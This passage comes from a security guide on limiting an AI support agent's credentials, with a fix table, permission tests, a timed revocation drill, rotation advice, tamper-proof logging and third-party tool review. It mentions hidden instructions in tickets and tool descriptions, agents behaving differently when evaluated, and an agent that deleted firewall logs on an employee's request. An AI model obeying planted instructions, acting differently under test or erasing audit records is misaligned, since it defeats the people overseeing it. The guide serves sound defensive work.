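| 1. Leaked token | A GitHub token in a settings file and in Git history | Token revoked, new key only in the vault | Old copies that still work | Low, though a forgotten script may stop |
| 2. GitHub access | 200 repositories, no expiry | One repository, one-hour tokens | Access that the task doesn't need | Low, but the agent stops if the fault is in other code |
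| 3. Database role | Read and write | Read only, for the tables it needs | Tampering and deletion | Low, but any writing needs another program |
| 4. Container | Privileged, root, host networking | Safe values, metadata address blocked | Access to the host and its cloud identity | Low here, higher for agents that build software |
| 5. Outgoing connections | Any address | Model provider, identity provider and tool servers | Most ways to send data out | Medium, as some real requests fail at first |
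| 6. Tool server login | Anyone can register a client, audience unchecked | Known clients only, audience checked | Strangers' clients and reused tokens | Medium, as staff register each client |
| 7. Log storage | On the agent's machine | A separate system that the agent can't alter | Erased evidence | Medium, as somebody has to maintain it |
| 8. Approval | A prompt for every tool call | One approval, for an issue's text before posting | Approval by reflex | Medium, as bug reports wait for a person |
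| 9. First credential | A client secret in a .env file | Workload identity | A stored secret that leads to others | Medium in a large cloud, high on the company's own servers |
| 10. Database login | One permanent password | A new login from the vault for each request | Copies that work for years | High, as lookups stop if the vault stops |
| 11. User identity | A shared automation account | A token that names Maya and the agent | Actions that nobody can trace, data shown to the wrong user | High, as several programs need changes |

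The fixes in the first four rows are mostly changes to settings, and they limit the damage whether the cause is a thief, a hidden instruction or the agent's own mistake. The last three require changes to programs. The database login is near the end because a read-only role already prevents the worst outcome, although a stolen password would still expose customers' records.

Some teams should reorder the list. A company still designing its agent could add the user's identity at the start, since adding it later means rewriting working software. For a coding agent on a developer's laptop, isolation should come first, as Docker recommends, because the laptop probably contains many credentials unrelated to the task. If an agent must be able to delete data, the company should first make sure the agent's credentials cannot delete the backups.

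### Tests that must succeed and tests that must fail

A changed setting doesn't always have the intended effect. For example, an administrator may create a read-only database role while the tool server keeps using the old login. After each change, the team should test one action the agent needs and one it should no longer be able to do. Corvic's test of its proxy paired successful and forbidden requests in the same way.

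| Change | Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub access | Create an issue in the billing repository | Read any other private repository |
| Database role | Look up a test customer | Change the test customer's address |
| Container | Start the agent and answer a question | Get a reply from the metadata address |
| Outgoing connections | Call the model provider | Reach an outside address that the company owns |
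| Tool server login | Connect with a registered client | Use a token meant for another company service |
| Vault policy | Read the agent's own secret | Log in as a different program |
| User identity | Read an order that Maya may see | Read an order that only her manager may see |

The team should also check why each forbidden action failed. If the test customer's address stays the same because somebody misspelled the table's name, the test hasn't shown that the permissions work. The database's log should show that it refused the action for lack of permission.

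A team should run these tests as an ordinary script inside the agent's environment, with the agent's credentials and without the model. If the team instead tells the agent to read another repository, the model may decline even though the token would allow it. The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. GitGuardian suggests asking, "If the agent ignores every instruction, what can it still do?", and a script tests this directly. At PocketOS, trying to delete an empty test volume with the domain token would have shown that the token allowed it.

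The team can then test the whole agent by putting a harmless instruction in a test ticket, such as a request to add a particular word to the next issue, and running the agent many times. If the word appears, a ticket can mislead the agent, but even if it doesn't, a cleverer instruction might still work.

### A timed revocation drill

A team that has never revoked a credential in a hurry is likely to discover missing permissions and forgotten programs during a real theft. The six agencies recommend testing the response to a compromised agent in advance. Maya's company could run a drill as follows.

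1. The organiser picks one of the agent's credentials, announces that it has leaked and starts a clock.

2. The person on duty finds out what the credential opens, which programs use it and who can revoke it.

3. That person halts the agent. In a July update, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends having a way to interrupt or stop an agent's work.

4. They revoke the credential at the service that issued it, not only in the vault.

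5. The organiser tries the old copy every minute until the service refuses it, and does the same with any tokens or database logins that somebody obtained with it.

6. The team issues a new credential, restarts the agent and repeats the tests that must succeed.

7. Somebody searches the logs for anything that the old credential created. Help Net Security lists new keys, accounts and role assignments as the usual ways for an intruder to stay.

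The fifth step matters because an exchanged token can still work after the original is revoked. Suppose the team takes 20 minutes to revoke Maya's token, and the thief exchanges it just before then. If the new token lasts 85 minutes, as in Lynch and Panchal's sample, and the tool server checks only the expiry time, the thief has access for up to 105 minutes. Cutting the new token's lifetime to 10 minutes reduces that to 30 minutes, whereas revoking Maya's token twice as fast reduces it only to 95.

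The team should compare its drill time with the speed of real attacks. The FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A drill that takes a day is too slow, and even a 20-minute drill would be too slow against the fastest known theft. Limiting what each credential can access therefore comes before speeding up revocation.

Revocation is also harder when an agent has accounts in several systems. Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, as one possible way to handle this. Until such tools are in place, the company needs a written list of each agent's accounts, and the team can use the drill to check whether the list is complete.

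### Is automatic rotation safe?

Help Net Security's article, written from GitGuardian's point of view, argues for automating both the rotation and revocation of credentials, because an automated attacker will act before a team that waits for a weekly maintenance slot. It also advises finding every application that depends on a credential before replacing it, to avoid an outage. GitGuardian's own guide, however, advises revoking a credential immediately after an incident. These recommendations can conflict if nobody knows what depends on the credential.

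Planned rotation can usually avoid an outage by overlapping the old and new credentials. The vault creates the new one while the old one still works, each program switches over, and the vault revokes the old one after the service's records show that nothing uses it. This requires a service that accepts both credentials at once and programs that can pick up a new credential while running. Many programs read a password only at start-up, so the first sign of trouble may be a failure hours later, when an old connection closes.

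A team should rotate credentials by hand first, in a test environment while the agent is running, and automate the process once it has succeeded several times. The automation must alert the team to programs that still use the old credential and confirm that the old credential no longer works.

After a theft, any overlap between the old and new keys gives the thief extra time, so the company must revoke the old key first and accept that something may stop working. This is an easy decision for the support agent, because Maya can look up payments herself for an afternoon. It is harder if the online shop uses the same key to take orders, which is a good reason not to share a key between an agent and an important service. Dynamic secrets avoid much of the problem because each program already expects its login to expire. The vault creates those logins with its own privileged account, which also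 needs rotation.

### Logs that name the user and the agent

A useful log entry for an agent's action includes the user, the agent, the credential's name, the tool, the record or repository involved, and whether the service allowed the request. Docker also recommends recording the order of the tool calls, which shows how the agent reached its result.

The simplest check is for someone who didn't build the system to pick an issue the agent filed last week and trace who asked for it and which customer records the agent read before filing it. If the GitHub record shows only the agent's own application, the issue needs a request number that leads to the log entry for the employee who asked. A second check is for two employees to make the same request at the same moment. If the two requests can't be told apart in the logs, the cause is probably a shared account or a missing request number.

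The agent must not be able to alter these records. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write anywhere. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete audit records before it is carried out. The team can check this by having the script try to delete a test entry, which must fail.

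Complete logs are also hard to read. The agencies acknowledge that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive records in which important events are easy to miss. Docker suggests recording what each agent normally does and raising an alert when it uses a tool for the first time or reaches an unfamiliar system. This works well for the support agent, which uses a few tools in predictable ways. A coding agent does something new almost every day, so its alerts should cover only a few serious events, such as access to a production system.

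### When a third-party component changes

An approval should apply to only one version of a component. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, saved approvals could let an altered kit keep the trust a developer had given to an earlier version. The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions that the organisation checks regularly.

When an update arrives, the reviewer should compare its permissions and the addresses it contacts with those of the old version. Docker also advises checking the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions. The team then repeats the tests. The most important are those that try forbidden actions and must fail, because people notice quickly when a tool stops working but not when it can do more than before.

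A remote tool server is harder to control because its operator can change it at any time without the company installing anything. The company can save the tool names and descriptions it approved and have its gateway block the server if they change. This check won't detect a change to the code behind an unchanged description, so limiting the permissions of the token the company gives the server is more dependable.

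The review should also look for components that nobody approved. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and a team can find the shadow servers on OWASP's list by doing the same for tool servers. Docker notes that an agent may start using different tools after its model is updated. The team then needs to repeat the test with the harmless instruction, but not the permission tests, because those don't involve the model.
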